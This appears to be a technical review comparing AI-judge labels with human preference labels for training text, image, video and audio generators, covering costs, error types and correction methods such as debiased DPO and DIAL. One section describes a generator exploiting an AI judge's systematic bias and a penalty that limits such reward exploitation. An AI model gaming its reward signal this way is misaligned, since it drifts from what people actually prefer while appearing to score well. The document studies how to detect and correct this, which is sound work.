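The fairest comparison keeps the outputs the same and changes only who labels them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues did this for text in 2024, training one model on human labels and another on AI labels. People preferred each to the starting model about equally often. In a direct comparison, people preferred the AI-labelled model's summaries 50% of the time and its answers in conversations testing helpfulness 52% of the time. On a test of harmlessness, evaluators judged 88% of the AI-labelled model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled model and 64% for the starting model. That test didn't measure whether the harmless answers were also useful. Combining the two kinds of label worked no better than using human labels alone.

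*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) kept human labels on a quarter of its pairs of generated images and had AI judges label the rest. The paper reports that simply mixing the two kinds of labels can pull the generator away from what people prefer. Correcting the training loss brought the results close to those from training on human labels alone. The correction helped most when the AI judge's labels differed most from people's.

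### Comparisons that change more than the labeller

Li, Xie and colleagues concluded that AI labels improve a vision-language model more broadly than human labels do. Their human labels came from RLHF-V, which contains corrected answers to about 1,400 prompts. For the AI labels, they drew 1,400 prompts from VLFeedback and paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with the lowest-rated one.

The AI pairs improved the model's perception and its score on a test of mixed skills, but hardly changed its score on a hallucination test. The human corrections improved the hallucination score but lowered the scores for reasoning and mixed skills. The two datasets were the same size but had different prompts and answers. The labellers also had different tasks, since GPT-4V rated helpfulness and ethics as well as accuracy. Each dataset mainly improved what its labels covered, so the experiment can't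 show which labeller was better.

When Li, Xie and colleagues varied how much of the AI-labelled VLFeedback dataset they used for training, performance stayed almost flat until they used about a fifth of it, or roughly 16,500 prompts. The full dataset raised the model's perception score from 1,439 to 1,540 and its hallucination score from 2.89 to 3.02 (higher is better). GPT-4V's individual ratings mattered, because the perception score fell to 1,210 when the researchers skipped them and always labelled GPT-4V's own answer as the winner.

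Wu, Huang and Wei compared their GPT-4V labels with three human datasets by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each. The AI-trained version won or tied in more than 50% of comparisons against each human-trained version. Because this figure includes ties, it doesn't show that the AI-trained version won more often than it lost. If 20% of comparisons were ties, a combined figure of 55% would mean 35% wins and 45% losses. The datasets also differed in size and prompts, and the smallest human one had only 25,000 choices.

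One large difference in their results probably comes from the question the labellers answered. After training with the reward model built on GPT-4V's labels, the generator produced unsafe images for 4.4% of a set of risky prompts. The rate was 22.3% with PickScore and 21.1% with the HPDv2 reward model, both of which learned from human choices. GPT-4V had rated every image for harmlessness, while the people had mostly chosen the image they liked. Human annotators asked to rate harmlessness might have produced a similar improvement.

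The authorship of the answers can matter more than the source of the labels. Yu, Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from RLHF-V and trained the model LLaVA 1.5 on three versions of the data:

| Training pairs | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Original human corrections | 28.5% |
| AI-labelled pairs, with human-corrected answers as the winners | 25.7% |
| AI-labelled pairs of the model's own answers | 10.1% |

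Most of the improvement came from using LLaVA 1.5's own answers. The human corrections were accurate, but the annotators had corrected answers from other models, whose typical mistakes differed from LLaVA 1.5's. A fair test would have people label LLaVA 1.5's own answers too.

### How a model can surpass its labeller

In their main experiment, Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5, which has 7 billion parameters, on labels from LLaVA-NeXT, which has 34 billion. The share of LLaVA 1.5's descriptions with an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. LLaVA-NeXT invented objects in 12.6% of its descriptions, more than the smaller model did after training.

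This is possible because writing a description and checking one are different tasks. If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, about 40% of its ten-claim descriptions will contain at least one error. Suppose the model also answers 5% of yes/no questions about single claims incorrectly. When it checks two ten-claim descriptions, one with no false claims and one with three, it will reject fewer claims in the accurate one about 98% of the time. A model that often makes mistakes when writing descriptions can therefore supply good labels, and a model trained on those labels can learn to avoid the mistakes.

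The training also used new answers from the model itself. In each of four rounds, the current version answered about 4,000 prompts and the judge labelled the answers, so the pairs reflected the errors the model was still making.

The smaller model did not surpass its labeller in general ability:

| Test | LLaVA 1.5 before training | LLaVA 1.5 after training | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object (lower is better) | 54.5% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
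| Answers with any hallucination, checked by people (lower is better) | 67.1% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Yes/no questions about images | 73.5% | 76.8% | 81.4% |
| Difficult questions about images | 33.3% | 35.4% | 51.6% |
| Overall wins against GPT-4V's answers | 16.2% | 22.5% | 35.4% |

Training made the model less likely to describe things that weren't there, but it remained far behind on questions that need knowledge or reasoning. The second row measures hallucination better than the 80.7% figure because it covers errors of every kind, and it shows a drop of about a third.

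The rate of invented objects fell from 19.4% to 4.5% for OmniLMM, the 12-billion-parameter model that labelled its own answers. Adding human corrections from RLHF-V to the AI labels reduced hallucinations further, but combining human and AI labels did not help for text. The human corrections may have helped here because they covered errors that the AI judge had missed.

### Random and systematic errors

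Random errors are equally likely to favour either output, as when a tired annotator clicks on the wrong image. Systematic errors consistently favour one kind of output, as when a judge picks the image with more saturated colours regardless of the prompt.

More data reduces the effect of random errors. Suppose 73% of people prefer image A, and random mistakes reverse 20% of the labels. A then wins 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 64% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two images' scores shrinks from about 1 to 0.57, but A still scores higher. If a share e of the labels is reversed, a developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to be as sure of the order as with error-free labels. The developer needs 2.8 times as many if 20% are reversed and 25 times as many if 40% are.

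More data does not reduce systematic errors. If a judge adds 0.5 points to the score of every saturated image, a saturated image will win 62% of comparisons with an equally good muted one. A million labels will only make the estimate of this false advantage more precise, and a reward model trained on them will learn it.

Two AI judges can have the same accuracy but very different effects on the generator trained on their labels. Suppose both match people on 80% of pairs. The first makes random mistakes, while the second is wrong only when it chooses a saturated image over a muted one that people prefer. A generator trained on the second judge's labels will produce more saturated images. If developers then use that judge to compare the new images, the pairs it gets wrong may become more common, so its accuracy can fall below 80%.

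The usual safeguard is the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Liu, Shi and Sun give the quantity that training tries to maximise:

average reward − τ × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. A larger τ limits how far the model can exploit a judge's errors, but it also limits genuine improvement, because the penalty applies to both.

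Human labels contain systematic errors too. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) found that annotators often favour slow videos, because current generators make fewer visible mistakes when there is little motion. A generator they trained on such labels produced videos with much less motion.

The researchers changed the pairs instead. They added noise to a real video twice and had the generator restore each copy. The two resulting videos had nearly the same movement but different details, so annotators could no longer favour the slower one. However, these pairs were less varied, and training on them preserved motion while reducing visual quality and fit to the prompt.

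The researchers recovered most of that loss by collecting a label for each short segment, such as one second, instead of one for the whole clip. In more than 60% of pairs, each video was better in at least one segment, which a single label would have hidden. This method used a third as many labelled pairs as ordinary DPO, matched it on visual quality and fit to the prompt, and produced much more motion.

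Short segments also made AI labels more useful. Off-the-shelf vision-language models judged five-second clips poorly but did well on the segments. Training on GPT's segment labels gave results close to those from human labels. But GPT labelled 55,000 pairs while people labelled only 10,000, so the larger number of GPT labels may have made up for their lower accuracy.

### What the labels cost

Broukhim and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour. Comparing two spoken answers took 136 seconds on average, so each comparison cost 12 × 136 / 3,600 = $0.45 before the recruitment platform's fees. Having nine people make the same comparison, which gave good reliability for the average rating, cost $4.08. The same comparison in text took 79 seconds and cost $0.26 per person.

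The clearest published price for AI labels is VLFeedback's 0.4 cents per prompt, but it dates from the time of GPT-4V. Li, Xie and colleagues put this at about 1/45 of the cost of human labels, although their table lists a human price of 50 cents, which would make it 1/125.

Prices have changed since then, and recordings can cost more to process than a still image. The table therefore includes a more cautious estimate, at ten times the VLFeedback price and with two requests per pair so that the judge can hear the answers in both orders:

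| Source of labels for 10,000 audio pairs | Cost |
|---|---|
| Nine people per pair | $40,800 |
| Three people per pair | $13,600 |
| One person per pair | $4,533 |
| AI judge, cautious estimate | $800 |
| AI judge, VLFeedback price | $40 |

Even on the cautious estimate, the AI labels cost less than a fifth as much as one human label per pair. A developer can spend some of the savings on extra labels to compensate if the judge's errors are random. If the errors are systematic, it makes more sense to spend the savings on human labels that can reveal them.

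### Dividing the work

A developer can have an AI judge label the easy pairs and people label the hard ones. Huang, Tu and colleagues did this for VA-Judger after a pilot with 200 hard pairs, each made up of two clips of similar quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of these pairs, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That is better than guessing, but too unreliable to train on.

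If an AI judge could handle 6,000 of 10,000 audio pairs, only the other 4,000 would need labels from three people each. At the prices above, the human labels would cost $5,440 instead of $13,600, and the AI labels would be an added cost. The developer should still have people check a random sample of the pairs the judge handles, because it can be consistently wrong about pairs that seem easy. Checking 500 pairs with three people each would cost $680.

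AI ratings can also determine how many people should judge each pair. Broukhim and colleagues propose two people if an AI model's ratings of the two answers differ by more than 9 points out of 100 for speech, or 23 for text, and three people otherwise. They estimate that this reduces the number of human judgments by about 33%, but that figure applies only to pairs judged by two people. If half the pairs qualify, the total reduction is about 17%.

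Developers can also use AI labels for some criteria and human labels for others. *V2A-DPO* (2026) describes training a model that adds sound to silent video. An automatic scorer supplied about 46,000 pairs by picking the best and worst of several soundtracks for each video. The scorer measured aesthetic appeal poorly, so the developers added 2,000 pairs labelled by people.

The human pairs made up about 4% of the total. If every pair has the same weight, the automatic labels will outweigh the human ones wherever the two conflict. A developer can give the human pairs more weight, or train a separate reward model on each criterion so that labels for other criteria don't affect the beauty model.

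### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

If people label a random sample of the pairs that an AI judge has labelled, the developer can measure the judge's error and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge compares a new generator with an old one on 20,000 pairs and prefers the new one 60% of the time. People label 500 of these pairs, chosen at random. On those 500, the judge prefers the new generator 62% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge therefore favours the new generator by 7 points too much, and the corrected win rate is:

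60% − (62% − 55%) = 53%

The uncorrected figure had a margin of error of less than 1 point, so the new generator looked clearly better. If the judge and people agree on 80% of the pairs, the corrected figure has a margin of about 4 points, so the two generators could be equally good.

How much the AI labels help depends on how often they match the human ones:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
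| 500 human labels alone | ±4.4 points |
| Corrected, 70% agreement | ±4.8 points |
| Corrected, 80% agreement | ±3.9 points |
| Corrected, 90% agreement | ±2.8 points |

In this example, the correction beats the human sample alone only if the judge and people agree on more than about 75% of pairs. On images from the same generator, Gemini 3 Pro matched people about 70% of the time, so AI labels of that quality would make the estimate worse. A developer can avoid this by applying only part of the correction when agreement is low:

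human result on the sample + w × (AI result on all pairs − AI result on the sample)

With w = 1, this is the full correction, and with w = 0, it ignores the AI labels.

The sample of human-labeled pairs used to measure the judge's error has to be random. If people label only the disputed pairs, the judge's error may be much larger on those than on the rest, and subtracting it from the overall result would correct too much. A developer who sends hard pairs to people therefore needs a separate random sample.

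This correction fixes an average but doesn't show which labels are wrong. Pham and colleagues apply the same idea to DPO training. Their loss uses the AI judge's probability as the target for every pair, then adds a correction on the pairs that people have also labelled. For those pairs, the target becomes:

AI probability + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI probability)

Suppose the AI judge gives the more saturated image a 70% chance of winning in every pair, but people prefer it only half the time. People have labelled a quarter of the pairs, so the multiplier is 4. If the person chose the saturated image, the target is 0.7 + 4 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.9. If not, it is 0.7 + 4 × (0 − 0.7) = −2.1. Neither is a possible probability, but the average over the human-labelled pairs is −0.1, and the average over all pairs is:

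0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × (−0.1) = 0.5

This is the share of people who prefer the saturated image. The method gives the right average even if the AI judge is poor, as long as people label a random subset. But it adds noise, because each human label counts for several pairs. With human labels on 1% of pairs, the multiplier would be 100, and a few careless clicks could have a large effect.

The judge also must not have been trained on the same human labels. Otherwise it would match those labels better than it would match human labels on the other pairs, and the correction would be too small for those other pairs. For this reason, Pham and colleagues used judges that other developers had already trained, such as Qwen2.5-VL. On their data, Qwen2.5-VL tended to favour a consistent style, while people cared more about photographic realism.

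### DIAL

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) combines many AI judges with a small number of human comparisons to rank a fixed set of items, such as competing models.

First, it separates each judge's preferences from its position bias. The judge's log-odds of choosing an item are the difference between the two items' scores, plus a fixed amount b if the item comes first or minus b if it comes second. The method can estimate b even if the judge never sees a pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. When the log-odds for the first item in each pair are added up, the scores cancel out:

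(A − B + b) + (B − C + b) + (C − A + b) = 3b

Second, the method finds the ranking that the judges broadly share and, optionally, the main ways they differ. Third, it uses the human comparisons to adjust this shared ranking to human preferences.

The third step needs few human labels because it has few numbers to estimate. Ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 independent scores. If people's scores follow the judges' shared pattern, the third step estimates only one number, which is how strongly people prefer the top models to the bottom ones.

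If people's scores don't quite follow that pattern, the shortcut adds an error that more human labels can't remove. Cai and colleagues calculate when it is still worth using. For 20 models, the approximate prediction errors are:

| Human comparisons | Human labels alone | Shared AI pattern, with a misfit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| 900 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

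The errors are measured as extra log loss per comparison. With this misfit, using the AI judges reduces error up to about 900 human comparisons and increases it beyond that. The adaptive version of DIAL therefore sets how much to rely on the judges by estimating how well each setting would predict a human comparison left out of the data.

The researchers tested DIAL with 21 AI judges and more than 410,000 judgments on three sets of text answers. On the largest set, which covered 20 models, DIAL's ranking agreed closely with separate human judgments even when it was trained on few human comparisons. Human labels alone did not always produce usable scores until there were 800 comparisons. When the researchers limited the AI data to 2,000 judgments, the adaptive version improved with more human labels, but the version that relied fully on the AI pattern hardly improved.

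DIAL depends on several assumptions that may not hold for images, video or sound:

- Each judge has the same position bias on every pair. In practice, the bias may be stronger when two outputs are close.
- The judge's comparisons are independent, given the scores and the order.
- Human preferences lie within the patterns found among the AI judges. If every judge overlooks distorted hands, no adjustment of their shared ranking can fully restore that criterion. The adaptive version can compensate by relying more on the human labels.
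- As in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, people share one set of scores and there are no ties.

DIAL also scores items that have been compared many times, so it is better suited to ranking 20 image generators than to labelling thousands of new pictures. For training data, a developer would need a method such as the corrected DPO loss, which uses the human sample to adjust what the generator learns from each pair.
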